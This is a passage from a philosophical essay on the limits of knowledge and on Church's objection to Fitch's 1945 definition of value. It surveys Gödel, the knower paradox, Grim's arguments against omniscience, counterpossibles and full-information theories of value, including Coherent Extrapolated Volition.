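To see why, suppose some machine produces exactly the truths we could ever prove. Gödel's proof then gives a true statement that the machine never produces, so we could never prove it. We couldn't refute it either, because it is true. The disjunction doesn't settle whether our minds are like machines. But the first option is false for an idealized reasoner who is a computer by definition, so there are questions she could never answer.

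This doesn't mean that any particular famous problem is beyond her. Mathematicians often solve problems after every earlier attempt has failed, so a long history of failure is poor evidence that no proof exists.

Alan Turing's halting problem shows another limit of computers. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose we had a checker that could. We could then write a new program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. If we gave the new program its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the checker can't exist.

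Turing proved that no computer can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any single program, a machine that always prints "yes" or always prints "no" may happen to be right. But a computer that never makes a mistake must fail to answer for some programs that run forever. It can eventually identify every program that stops by running it, so if it also identified every program that runs forever, it would answer correctly for all programs, which Turing showed is impossible.

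More time or memory, or even the ability to finish any finite calculation, doesn't remove these limits. But a reasoner who could finish infinitely many steps could run a program forever and see whether it ever stopped. Grim discusses a similar reasoner, who may conclude that something holds for every number after proving it separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. With enough reasoning of this kind, she could know every truth of elementary arithmetic. But Grim adds that such a system deals only with finite sets, and that systems for infinite sets remain incomplete. Reasoners who can finish infinitely many steps also have a halting problem about which of their own calculations stop.

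Grim describes another attempt, by the logician Solomon Feferman, that starts with a set of axioms and repeatedly adds statements that the previous axioms are reliable. Adding only statements that they are consistent isn't enough to prove every truth of elementary arithmetic, however long the additions continue. But Feferman showed that adding stronger statements, called reflection principles, is enough if the additions continue beyond every finite stage. Grim doubts that this is a good model of a perfect knower. The way each stage is described can affect what the axioms prove, and a system may prove a statement that amounts to its own consistency without containing the information that the statement is about that system.

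### Knowing that one knows only truths

Gödel's argument suggests that a computable reasoner can't know everything about herself. If she knew exactly which rules produce all her mathematical knowledge, and that those rules produce only truths, she could follow Gödel's proof to derive a statement that those rules can't produce.

Richard Montague and David Kaplan proved a related result in 1960. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, explains that it concerns theories in which "knows" is a predicate, a word that applies to sentences in the way that "is long" does. If the language contains enough arithmetic, it has a sentence k that is true if and only if Ann doesn't know k. This is the knower sentence that dialetheists use, restricted to one person. Now suppose three things:

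- Ann knows only true sentences.
- Ann knows that if she knows k, then k is true.
- Ann knows whatever follows from what she knows, and she knows basic arithmetic.

Ann can now go through the knower argument herself. If she knew k, it would be true, and then she wouldn't know it. So she can work out that she doesn't know k, which makes k true. But she has then derived k, so she knows it, which is a contradiction.

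Montague proved a similar result for necessity in 1963, and *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both results as generalizations of Tarski's theorem about truth. Tarski had shown that in a language with enough arithmetic, no predicate can work the way "is true" seems to, with "'Snow is white' is true" equivalent to "snow is white", and so on for every other sentence.

*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) removes the contradiction by weakening the assumption that Ann knows that her own knowledge is factive. She still knows only truths, but she can't use this as a premise in her reasoning. Alexander made the same change in his model for Fitch's paradox. Bob may then know k even though Ann doesn't, just as he may know "p, and Ann never knows that p". The drawback is that Ann seems not to know something anybody could learn from a dictionary, since it is part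 of the meaning of "know" that people know only truths.

Gorbow keeps a single predicate for knowledge but uses a separate predicate for truth. His axiom is that whatever Ann knows is *true*. By Tarski's theorem, this truth predicate can't work in the ordinary way for every sentence, so we can't always infer k from "k is true", as Ann's reasoning did.

Philosophers often take Montague's theorems to show that "knows" should attach to propositions instead of sentences, as K does in Fitch's proof. But Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that this change alone doesn't avoid the paradox. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, makes a similar argument about necessity without relying on the disputed rule that whatever we can prove is necessary.

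Making Ann a better reasoner doesn't remove the limit on what she can know, because the contradiction arises only if she draws all the right conclusions. Church's fools can avoid the contradiction because they might never infer k from the premises. We can remove the limit by making Ann less ideal or by giving up one of the other assumptions.

In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses the paradox to argue that there can't be an omniscient being. If God doesn't know the sentence "God doesn't know this sentence", it seems to be true, so there is a truth that God doesn't know. But if God does know it, it is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. A believer can reply that the sentence doesn't express a proposition, so there is no truth for God to miss. Goodsell and colleagues' printer case gave us an independent reason to think that some meaningful-looking sentences don't express what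 they seem to.

### Whether there is a set of all truths

Grim's best-known argument against omniscience doesn't depend on rules, computers or sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose there is a set T of all truths. For every subset of T, there is a truth about whether "snow is white" belongs to it. Each subset gives a different truth, so there are at least as many truths as subsets.

But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose we pair each truth in T with a different collection of truths from T. One collection contains exactly those truths in T that don't belong to the collection they're paired with. If some truth were paired with this collection, it would belong to the collection if and only if it didn't. So no truth is paired with it, and there are more collections than members of T. Since there are at least as many truths as collections, T leaves out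 some truth.

Grim concludes that omniscience is impossible because an omniscient being's knowledge would form a set of all truths, and no such set can exist. In his view, there is always more to know, just as there is always a larger natural number.

This argument doesn't identify a truth that nobody could know. Each set of truths leaves out some truth, but a larger set can include it. So the argument counts against the possibility of omniscience, but not against the knowability principle.

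*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993) is an exchange of letters about whether omniscience requires a set of all truths. Alvin Plantinga agrees that there is probably no such set, but he doesn't see why an omniscient being needs one. He argues that we can say every proposition is either true or not true without gathering all propositions into a set, and that we can say God knows every true proposition in the same way.

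Grim answers that his argument doesn't need sets. Suppose there is a property that all truths have and nothing else does. We can then pair each truth with a property, and consider the property of being a truth that lacks the property paired with it. No truth can be paired with this property. Grim thinks this shows that we can't even speak about all truths.

Plantinga replies that there may be no such property. He finds this much easier to believe than the claim that nobody can say anything about all propositions. Grim objects that Plantinga has no general rule for deciding which properties to reject. Grim also thinks the problem will return, because even if "being a truth that lacks its paired property" isn't a property, it is still some sort of condition, and there is a truth about every such condition.

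Plantinga's strongest point is that Grim's conclusion seems to undermine itself. "No proposition is about all propositions" looks like a proposition about all propositions. The argument's premises are also about all propositions, so they would not exist if the conclusion were true. Lembke (2012) agrees that Grim's position is incoherent for this reason.

Grim's favourite response is that he doesn't have to assert the conclusion himself, only show Plantinga that Plantinga's own beliefs lead to a contradiction. If someone proposes a particular set of all truths, or a particular omniscient being, Grim can show what has been left out without making a claim about all propositions. Plantinga thinks even these arguments rely on premises about all propositions.

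Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" and "proposition", unlike "horse", don't pick out a legitimate kind of thing. If so, the lack of a set of all truths doesn't show that omniscience is impossible.

Grim's argument also depends on what propositions are. It assumes that there is a different truth for every collection of truths. But a collection couldn't have had different members, so if "snow is white" belongs to a certain collection, it does so necessarily. An intensionalist, who counts all necessary truths as the same proposition, can therefore say that Grim's truths are all the same truth, so an omniscient being would need to know only one proposition to know them all.

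## Fitch's definition of value and Church's objection to it

Church's proof began as an objection to a theory of value. In early 1945, while the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was reviewing Fitch's paper "A Definition of Value", Church argued that its definition failed because there are truths that a person can't know. Joe Salerno traced this history through papers at Yale, Princeton and Columbia, which he lists in *Fitch, Church and Nagel Papers* (2006).

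### The paper that Fitch withdrew

Church refereed the paper anonymously for Ernest Nagel, one of the journal's editors. His first report, handwritten in January or February 1945, contains the earliest known version of the proof. By 6 March, Fitch had returned the manuscript with replies. Church answered them in a second report, which also set out the proof more formally. On 13 April, Nagel wrote to Church that Fitch had withdrawn the paper because of a defect in his definition of value.

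Fitch returned to the subject in his presidential address to the Association for Symbolic Logic. He gave it in Atlantic City in December 1961 (on the 27th according to the printed version, the 23rd according to Salerno's list) and published it in 1963 as *A logical analysis of some value concepts*. In a footnote he credits a theorem to an anonymous referee of a 1945 paper that he never published, which he says contained "some of the ideas of the present paper". The referee remained anonymous until 2005, when Salerno identified him as Church. Church's two referee reports later appeared in *New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, which Salerno edited.

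Fitch's 1945 manuscript is not on Salerno's list, so the best evidence about the original definition is Church's reply. In the passage that Goodsell and colleagues quote, Church discusses what one agent could believe at one time and asks what is "empirically possible" for that agent. This suggests that the definition involved laws of psychology as well as logic. The theorem that made the 1963 article famous is about everybody at every time, but the objection to the definition doesn't need such a general result. A definition of what is valuable to Ann faces a problem if there is a truth that Ann can't know, even if Bob can.

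By 1963, Fitch was considering only truths that can be known. The 1945 definition presumably lacked this restriction, since the restriction answers Church's objection.

### How the definition collapses

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitch's definition was roughly that x is valuable to s just in case there is a truth p such that, if s knew p, s would desire x. If Kₛp means that s knows that p, and Dₛx means that s desires x, the definition is:

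x is valuable to s ↔ ∃p (p ∧ (Kₛp □→ Dₛx))

Suppose Ann is the diner who wants the satay because she doesn't know that it contains peanuts, to which she is allergic. If she knew about the peanuts, she would want to avoid the satay. So Fitch's definition correctly implies that avoiding it is valuable to her.

Now suppose the waiter drops the plate on the way to Ann's table, and she never finds out what was in the satay. Let p be the proposition that the satay contains peanuts, and let x be eating the satay.

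| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ ¬Kₐp | The satay contains peanuts, and Ann never knows that it does. | The story |
| 2 | ¬◊Kₐ(p ∧ ¬Kₐp) | Ann couldn't know the statement at line 1. | The first part of the Church–Fitch proof, applied to Ann |
| 3 | Kₐ(p ∧ ¬Kₐp) □→ Dₐx | If Ann knew that statement, she would want to eat the satay. | The if-part is impossible, so the conditional is vacuously true. |
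| 4 | x is valuable to Ann | Eating the satay is valuable to Ann. | From 1 and 3, by the definition |

The argument works for any x. If we replace "eat the satay" with "avoid the satay" or "eat the menu", line 3 is still true, so these are valuable to Ann as well. The argument also works for anyone else who fails to know at least one truth, so the definition makes everything, and its opposite, valuable to all of them.

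Church suggested that a fool might know a conjunction without knowing its halves, which would block line 2. But the definition of value would then work only for such people, which Fitch would be unlikely to want. Williamson's later proof also shows that there is a truth Ann cannot know, without assuming that she knows the halves of the conjunctions she knows.

Line 3 relies on a theory of conditionals that Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed after Fitch's article. On this theory, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B is true in all the possible situations that make A true but otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so B is false in none of them and the conditional is true.

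In 1945, logicians had a simpler conditional that gives the same result. Church's second report used the system of C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford. In that system, "A strictly implies B" means "necessarily, if A then B", so A can't be true without B. If A can't be true at all, it can't be true without B, so it strictly implies every B. If Fitch's "would" meant something like this, he couldn't deny line 3.

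### Restricting the definition to knowable truths

Fitch's repair was to consider only truths that can be known. The definition then doesn't cover line 1, which blocks the argument. But the restriction works only if "can be known" means that the person in question could know the truth. Bob could know that the satay contains peanuts and that Ann never finds out. If Bob's being able to know this were enough, the definition would still depend on what *Ann* would want if she knew it, and everything would again be valuable to her.

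Ann could know tomorrow that the satay contained peanuts and that she didn't know this tonight, but she couldn't know both tonight. So if the definition is about what she would want tonight, the truth has to be one she could know tonight.

The repaired definition is:

x is valuable to s ↔ ∃p (p ∧ ◊Kₛp ∧ (Kₛp □→ Dₛx))

At first sight, this seems to matter little. Ann can't know both that the satay contains peanuts and that she never knows it, but she could know that it contains peanuts, and that knowledge would be enough to make her want to avoid it.

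Sometimes the second half matters as well. It would be valuable to Ann for the waiter to warn her about the peanuts. But if she already knew about them, she would have no need of a warning and might not want one. The warning is valuable because the satay contains peanuts *and* she doesn't know it, which is exactly what she can't know. Fitch could look for another truth that would make her want a warning, such as that menus often fail to mention peanuts. But he would be relying on there always being a suitable substitute. (Philosophers call this kind of mistake, where supposing that someone is informed changes the case, the conditional fallacy.)

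The repair also leaves a problem unrelated to unknowable truths. The definition requires only that there be some truth such that Ann would want the satay if she knew it. She already knows that the restaurant is open, and she wants the satay. On the standard theory, a conditional is true if both of its parts are true, so it is true that if she knew the restaurant was open, she would want the satay. By this reasoning, everything that anyone already wants is valuable to them, if they know anything at all.

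One could reply that "valuable" means only valuable in some respect. Eating the satay might be valuable to Ann because of its taste, and avoiding it might be valuable because of her allergy. This reading makes it less surprising that both are valuable, but it doesn't explain why knowing that the restaurant is open should make eating the satay valuable in any respect.

Worse, the method that Williamson used against Tennant, with the fragment of Roman pottery, also works against Fitch's repair. Consider this statement:

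- The satay contains peanuts, and if Ann ever knows that it does, she wants to eat it.

"If" again has its weak logical sense, so the statement is true simply because the satay contains peanuts and Ann never finds out.

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ (Kₐp → Dₐx) | The statement above is true. | The satay contains peanuts, and Ann never knows that it does. |
| 2 | ◊Kₐ(p ∧ (Kₐp → Dₐx)) | Ann could know it. | A treatment might have cured her allergy, and she might have known about the peanuts and known that she wanted the satay anyway. |
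| 3 | Kₐ(p ∧ (Kₐp → Dₐx)) □→ Dₐx | If she knew it, she would want to eat the satay. | She would know about the peanuts, by distribution. The second half would be true, by factivity. |
| 4 | x is valuable to Ann | Eating the satay is valuable to Ann. | From 1, 2 and 3, by the repaired definition |

Again, x could be almost anything. As long as Ann could have known about the peanuts and wanted to eat the menu, a similar statement makes eating the menu valuable to her. So under the repaired definition, anything she could want while knowing about the peanuts is valuable to her. This time, no conditional has an impossible if-part.

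Fitch would have to exclude the new statements as well. If Ann found out about the peanuts, she would not want the satay, and the statement would be false. He could do this by excluding truths that would become false if the person found out the relevant facts. The pottery case suggested the same exception for anti-realists.

Alternatively, he could require that Ann's knowledge *cause* her desire. In the example, the desire is part of what Ann would know, not a result of knowing it. The 1963 article cites Arthur Burks's work on the logic of causal propositions, so Fitch may have had such a requirement in mind. It would also exclude the fact that the restaurant is open, which didn't cause Ann's desire for satay.

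### Whether every conditional with an impossible if-part is true

The other way to save the original definition is to deny that Ann would want to eat the satay, the menu and everything else if she knew an unknowable truth. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-part a counterpossible. The usual examples come from Daniel Nolan and involve the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, is impossible. Now compare two conditionals:

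- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

The first seems false, because the children would not have known about it and had more urgent things to care about. Yet on the standard theory, both conditionals are true.

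Williamson defends the standard theory in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* (2017). His main argument starts from the idea that a conditional is about what happens in the situations where its if-part is true. If there are no such situations, the then-part can make no difference, so conditionals with impossible if-parts must be either all true or all false. They must all be true, because "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have squared the circle" is trivially true.

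Williamson also thinks that critics confuse being true with being informative. On the standard theory, "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true because the theorem is a necessary truth. Critics object that Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by relying on this conditional. Williamson replies that a mathematician can rely only on what she has already established, and nobody could have used the conditional without first having some reason to accept it. This seems right, but it answers only one objection to the standard theory.

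Williamson compares the children's case to "Every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but modern logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains. He thinks we usually follow a rule of thumb that once we accept "If A were the case, B would be", we reject "If A were the case, B would not be". This works well when A is possible, but in the Hobbes case A is impossible. We accept that the children wouldn't have cared, and so we wrongly reject the claim that they would have.

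Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, answer that this rule doesn't fit our judgments. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. The rule can't explain this, because under it we reject one only after we have accepted the other.

Berto and colleagues reject the first step of Williamson's main argument by adding impossible situations to the possible ones. In some impossible situations Hobbes squares the circle, and the children still don't care. Such situations don't have to obey logic, so a contradiction can be true in one without everything else being true there. But when the if-part of a conditional is possible, Berto and colleagues consider only possible situations, so ordinary conditionals behave as they do on the standard theory.

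Williamson finds it implausible that conditionals should behave so differently when their if-parts are impossible. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, since they are the same planet. But compare:

- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus.
- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

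The first is trivially true, and replacing one name in it with another gives the second. Berto and colleagues count the second as false, so they must say that swapping names preserves truth in the rocket case but not here.

Kocurek, in *On the Substitution of Identicals in Counterfactual Reasoning*, argues that people who count some counterpossibles as false hold an unstable position. If swapping two names for the same thing can change a conditional's truth value when the if-part is impossible, it can also do so when the if-part is possible. He suggests that they should treat all such conditionals as partly about what we know or how we represent things. The title of Salerno's *Epistemic Counterpossibilism* (2026) suggests a similar approach. Defenders of the standard theory could similarly explain why the conditional about the children seems false by saying that we read it as a claim about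 our evidence. Dohrn, in *Are Counterpossibles Epistemic?* (2021), doubts this explanation, because the conditional still seems false when we clearly mean it as a claim about the world.

Kocurek also mentions philosophers who think that all counterpossibles are false. This view would help Fitch most directly, because no truth that Ann can't know would make anything valuable to her, and he wouldn't have to state his restriction. But these philosophers have to reject "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have squared the circle". Adding ◊Kₛp to the definition has the same effect without requiring any particular view of conditionals.

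If Berto and colleagues are right, Fitch can deny that Ann would want to eat the menu if she knew an unknowable truth. But this doesn't make the original definition work, because the argument with the modified pottery statement still succeeds. The if-part of the conditional in that argument is possible, and for such conditionals their theory agrees with the standard one. So Fitch needs a further restriction whatever we decide about counterpossibles. Either of the two suggested above would also handle the statement that Ann never knows about the peanuts, by excluding it or by stopping it from making everything valuable.

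### What Ann would want if she knew an unknowable truth

Denying that all counterpossibles are true also leaves open which ones are true. For example, would Ann want to eat the satay if, impossibly, she both knew that it contains peanuts and never knew that it does?

If we focus on the first half of what she knows, she knows about the peanuts and wants to avoid the satay, but if we focus on the second half, she doesn't know about them and still wants to eat it. There are impossible situations of both kinds, and the question gives us no basis for choosing between them.

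Berto and colleagues would say that this depends on the context, as it does for ordinary conditionals. They mention an example that David Lewis discussed, about what Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s, but catapults if we hold fixed the army he actually had. Someone who makes either claim can explain what she was holding fixed.

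Berto and colleagues use the same idea to answer Williamson's objection about mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician might argue that if n were the largest prime, then n! + 1 (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, plus 1) would be prime, because no prime up to n divides it, but also not prime, because it is larger than n. Williamson asks why anyone should trust this reasoning if arithmetic might be different in an impossible situation. Berto and colleagues reply that in a proof we keep the rest of arithmetic the same, although we needn't in other conversations.

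This answer works well in mathematics, where the purpose of the proof determines what to keep. It is less helpful for defining value, because whether eating the satay is valuable to Ann shouldn't depend on whether the people discussing it are more interested in the peanuts or in her ignorance of them.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have tried to say more exactly which impossible situations count. As Williamson describes their account, an impossible situation is a set of sentences. One set is closer to reality than another if fewer of its sentences contradict the background facts that the context holds fixed. If two sets tie, the closer one is the one that respects more of the implications the speaker could work out without evidence.

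Applied to Ann, this account seems to give different answers depending on what counts as a background fact:

| Background facts | The closest impossible situation | What Ann wants |
|---|---|---|
| They include that Ann never knows about the peanuts. | She knows the whole conjunction without knowing its first half. | to eat the satay |
| They don't include this. | She knows the whole conjunction and its first half. | to avoid the satay |

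In the first row, the closest version of Ann is one of Church's fools. In the second, the tie-breaking rule favours a version of her who draws the obvious conclusion. So the result still depends on context. Williamson also doubts that counting contradictory sentences gives a useful measure when both sets are infinite, and *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* derives a counterintuitive result from the account.

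Some questions about what a person would want if she knew an unknowable truth do have a clear answer. Suppose Ann knew, impossibly, both that Caesar had an even number of hairs and that she never knows he did. Neither half has anything to do with her dinner, so she would presumably still want the satay whichever half we focus on, but we learn only what she already wanted.

The paradox of idealization provides a harder case. Suppose that a certain drug would cure Ann's allergy, but that only a reasoner with a superhuman memory could work this out, and there are no such reasoners. Nobody could know this whole truth. If we imagine Ann as she is, but somehow aware of it, she would want the drug. If we imagine her with the memory she would need, it is less clear what she would want, because such a different mind might not care about the same things. Under the restricted definition, we ask what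 she would want if she knew only that the drug would cure her, so we don't have to suppose that she knows the whole truth. But she would still need the superhuman memory to know that the drug would cure her, so it remains doubtful whether she would want what the actual Ann wants.

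## What full-information theories of value require

Fitch defines value by what Ann would want if she knew one particular truth. Most later theories of this kind appeal to what somebody would want, or approve of, if she knew a great many truths at once. They differ over how many, and several describe the required knowledge in more than one way. Some of these descriptions are impossible to satisfy.

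### What the informed person has to know

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer is impartial and consistent, can imagine anything vividly, and knows every fact except ethical ones. Firth had to exclude ethical facts because defining rightness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right would be circular. Other versions require less knowledge. Kawall (2006) notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that these theories commonly require the observer to be fully informed about the case she is judging, and that many make her omniscient.

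Richard Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. On his view, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, without rewards, moralizing or pressure from others. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt describing this information as "knowable propositions" in a 1969–70 paper and as "available information" or "established facts" in his 1979 book.

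In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and with "full factual and nomological information" about his constitution, capacities, circumstances, history "and so on". ("Nomological" means about the laws of nature.) Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie. Railton adds in a footnote that there is no more information for such a person to get, although the list seems to cover only Lonnie and his surroundings.

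David Lewis puts less emphasis on factual knowledge. His *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted as possible, in imagination, with what it would be like for the thing to come about. Someone could read every study of parenthood and still lack this acquaintance with being a parent.

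Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the same idea to what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. He proposes that it carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, to the extent that these wishes agree. To explain "knew more", he imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew this. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* has a much stronger condition, that we knew everything the AI knew.

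In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses this proposal as a form of "indirect normativity", or leaving some of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence instead of relying on our own guesses. His reason is that a superintelligence, even one that didn't know everything, would be better at intellectual work than we are and might see past our confusions.

### Five requirements

We can test these descriptions on the model with two situations, using Ann's satay in place of Caesar's hairs. In the first, the sauce came from an unlabelled jar, so even the cook doesn't know what is in it. The waiter drops the plate, and nobody ever finds out that the satay contained peanuts. In the second, Ann tests the sauce before she eats.

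| | Nobody tests the sauce (actual) | Ann tests the sauce |
|---|---|---|
| The satay contains peanuts | true | true |
| Ann knows that it does | false | true |
| It does, and nobody ever knows that it does | true | false |
| Ann knows that it does and that nobody ever knows it | false | false |
| Actually, it does, and nobody ever knows that it does | true | true |

The informed Ann lives in the right-hand situation. The next table lists five things that "informed" could mean there. As before, @p means that p is true in the actual situation, and Kₐp means that Ann knows that p. Rp means that p is relevant to what she wants.

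| What the informed Ann knows | Formula, true on the right | What this includes |
|---|---|---|
| every actual truth | ∀p (@p → Kₐp) | The satay contains peanuts. Nobody ever knows that it does. |
| every truth about her own situation | ∀p (p → Kₐp) | The satay contains peanuts. She knows that it does. |
| every actual truth, as a truth about the actual situation | ∀p (@p → Kₐ@p) | Actually, the satay contains peanuts, and nobody ever knows that it does. |
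| every relevant actual truth | ∀p ((@p ∧ Rp) → Kₐp) | The satay contains peanuts, and whatever else is relevant. |
| more than she actually knows | ∃p (@p ∧ @¬Kₐp ∧ Kₐp) | The satay contains peanuts, for example. |

If Ann could know every actual truth, then every actual truth would be knowable. So a theory that relies on this requirement is committed to the knowability principle and, by the Church–Fitch proof, to the claim that somebody already knows everything.

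The other four requirements carry no such commitment. The third row of the first table is an unknowable truth, which makes it a counterexample to the knowability principle. But the informed Ann can know everything about her own situation, or everything about ours as a fact about ours. She can know more than the actual Ann does, and she can know every relevant truth as long as the relevant truths don't include that nobody ever knows about the peanuts. A supporter of a full-information theory can therefore agree with the realist that some truths are unknowable. Railton, for example, holds a realist view of truth.

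### Knowing every actual truth

If Ann knew every actual truth, she would know both that the satay contains peanuts and that nobody ever knows this. That is impossible, because if she knew that the satay contains peanuts, it would be false that nobody ever knows it.

This argument is simpler than the Church–Fitch proof because it doesn't use distribution. Ann has to know two separate truths here, so appealing to Church's fools doesn't avoid the problem. Neither does Fitch's restriction to knowable truths. Ann could know about the peanuts if she tested the sauce, and if she saw the jar smashed and washed away, she could know that nobody ever finds out about them. Each truth is knowable on its own, but nobody could know both. Brandt's phrase "knowable propositions" has the same defect if he meant that the person should be aware of all of them together.

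The peanuts matter to Ann, but the same problem arises with any truth she doesn't know, even the number of Caesar's hairs. So no one who isn't already omniscient can meet this requirement. If we adopt it anyway, we are back to asking what people would want if the impossible happened.

Firth's exclusion of ethical facts doesn't solve the problem, because facts about what is in a sauce and who knows it aren't ethical. Unlike the informed Ann, his observer can know that the satay contains peanuts and that Ann never finds out, because he isn't Ann. But he can't know that it contains peanuts and that *nobody* ever finds out. He also can't know that there are no ideal observers, although this is presumably true.

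Yudkowsky's later condition, that we knew everything the AI knew, could mean what the AI actually knows or what it *would* know if we were informed. Suppose the AI knows that the diamond is in box B and that Fred never finds out. Fred couldn't know both of these things. But if Fred were informed, the AI would know that he had found out, and Fred could know this too. The second reading is more charitable and probably what Yudkowsky meant. The first is as impossible to satisfy as knowing every truth, even though it requires only what an actual knower knows, which is far less.

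### Knowing everything about one situation

If the informed Ann knows every truth about her own situation, she knows that the satay contains peanuts and that she knows this. She doesn't have to know that nobody ever finds out about the peanuts, because in her situation somebody does. This requirement is possible omniscience with the extra condition that a single person knows everything, and the Church–Fitch proof doesn't refute it. (Grim's Cantorian argument might, if it works.) Railton's footnote fits this requirement best. The informed person knows that he has nothing left to learn, which is true of him but not of Lonnie.

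The drawback is that the informed Ann's knowledge is about a different situation from ours, perhaps a very different one. Someone there has counted Caesar's hairs, and Ann has a mind that can hold every fact. We can hope that the satay and her allergy are still the same. But the informed Ann can't share the actual Ann's ignorance, which sometimes affects what is good for the actual Ann, as it did when she needed a warning about the peanuts. The informed Ann needs no warning, and she can't tell from what she knows about her own situation that the actual Ann would need one.

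She would know this if she knew all the actual truths as truths about the actual situation. From the situation in the right-hand column, she would know that in our situation the satay contains peanuts and nobody ever finds out. This is Edgington's principle applied to every truth at once, and Railton needs something like it for Lonnie-Plus to advise Lonnie about a condition that Lonnie-Plus isn't in.

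Edgington had trouble explaining how somebody in another situation could think about ours and learn about it. A theorist of value such as Railton has less to explain. An anti-realist claims that people could *find out* each truth, so she must explain how, whereas Railton can suppose that the informed person already has the information, much as Chalmers supposes that his reasoner has a complete description of the world. But the person must still be able to think about our situation in particular, and an intensionalist will say that there is nothing substantial here to know.

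This requirement is also very demanding. If Ann knew everything about our world, including every stranger's thoughts, she might have little in common with the actual Ann, who ordered satay.

### Knowing what is relevant

A theorist can avoid such a strange person by requiring the idealized Ann to know only the relevant truths. The actual Ann doesn't need to know about moss to decide what to eat. But something has to determine which truths are relevant, and they may include truths that nobody could know together. In the example, the satay contains peanuts and Ann doesn't know it, and both facts bear on whether she needs a warning. If both count as relevant, the idealized Ann can't know every relevant truth. A theorist can avoid this problem by letting her know them as truths about the actual situation.

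As Piper explains in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt counts information as relevant to a person's desire if it would affect that desire. Piper objects that this is circular, since Brandt also says that relevant information will affect desires. She gives the example of someone who wants to drink herself into oblivion and has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If reading this doesn't weaken her desire, then by Brandt's definition the information isn't relevant to it, and we can't criticize her for ignoring relevant facts.

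The charge of circularity seems too strong. If we define a soluble substance as one that would dissolve, it is no surprise that soluble substances dissolve. But Piper is right about the consequence. According to Sennett, Brandt admitted that some desires are so firmly established in childhood that no information would remove them, and he counted them as rational. Sennett's example is an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If he fully appreciates all of this and still wants to drink, his desire is rational by Brandt's definition.

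We might instead let an expert decide which facts are relevant. A dietitian would tell Ann about peanuts and leave out how satay smells over charcoal, but this choice already reflects a view about what matters in a meal. Zhuang (2025) gives a clearer example of this difficulty in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. The festival seems relevant if listening to music is good for David in itself, but the theory was supposed to determine whether it is.

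Zhuang thinks that Railton has three ways to answer, none of them satisfactory:

- Only the informed David can tell whether music is good for him. The theory then seems to explain what is good for David by what David thinks is good for him.
- We can tell from what David already likes. This leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it, and it makes David's good depend on his present state of mind.
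- We can tell from what David would like if he were informed. But if the actual David feels nothing when he hears music, it is unclear why this gives him a reason to go.

Railton has a reasonable reply to the first point. For him, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and what the liquids would do. Lonnie-Plus's wish is based on those facts, but it isn't what makes the liquids good for Lonnie. There could be similar facts about David, whether or not anybody can identify them. The third point is harder to answer, since it doesn't depend on what anybody can know.

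The difficulty of deciding what is relevant also explains why Firth and others require the observer to be omniscient. If he knows everything, nobody has to choose the facts for him, and the irrelevant ones won't affect his reactions. Kawall considers the worry that they might, so that an observer's attitude to a white lie could depend on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. He answers that this is possible but that we have no reason to believe it. He also denies that we must be omniscient to work out how the observer would react, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Omniscience is therefore a convenient requirement, so long as it doesn't mean knowing every actual truth.

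### Knowing more, and where to stop

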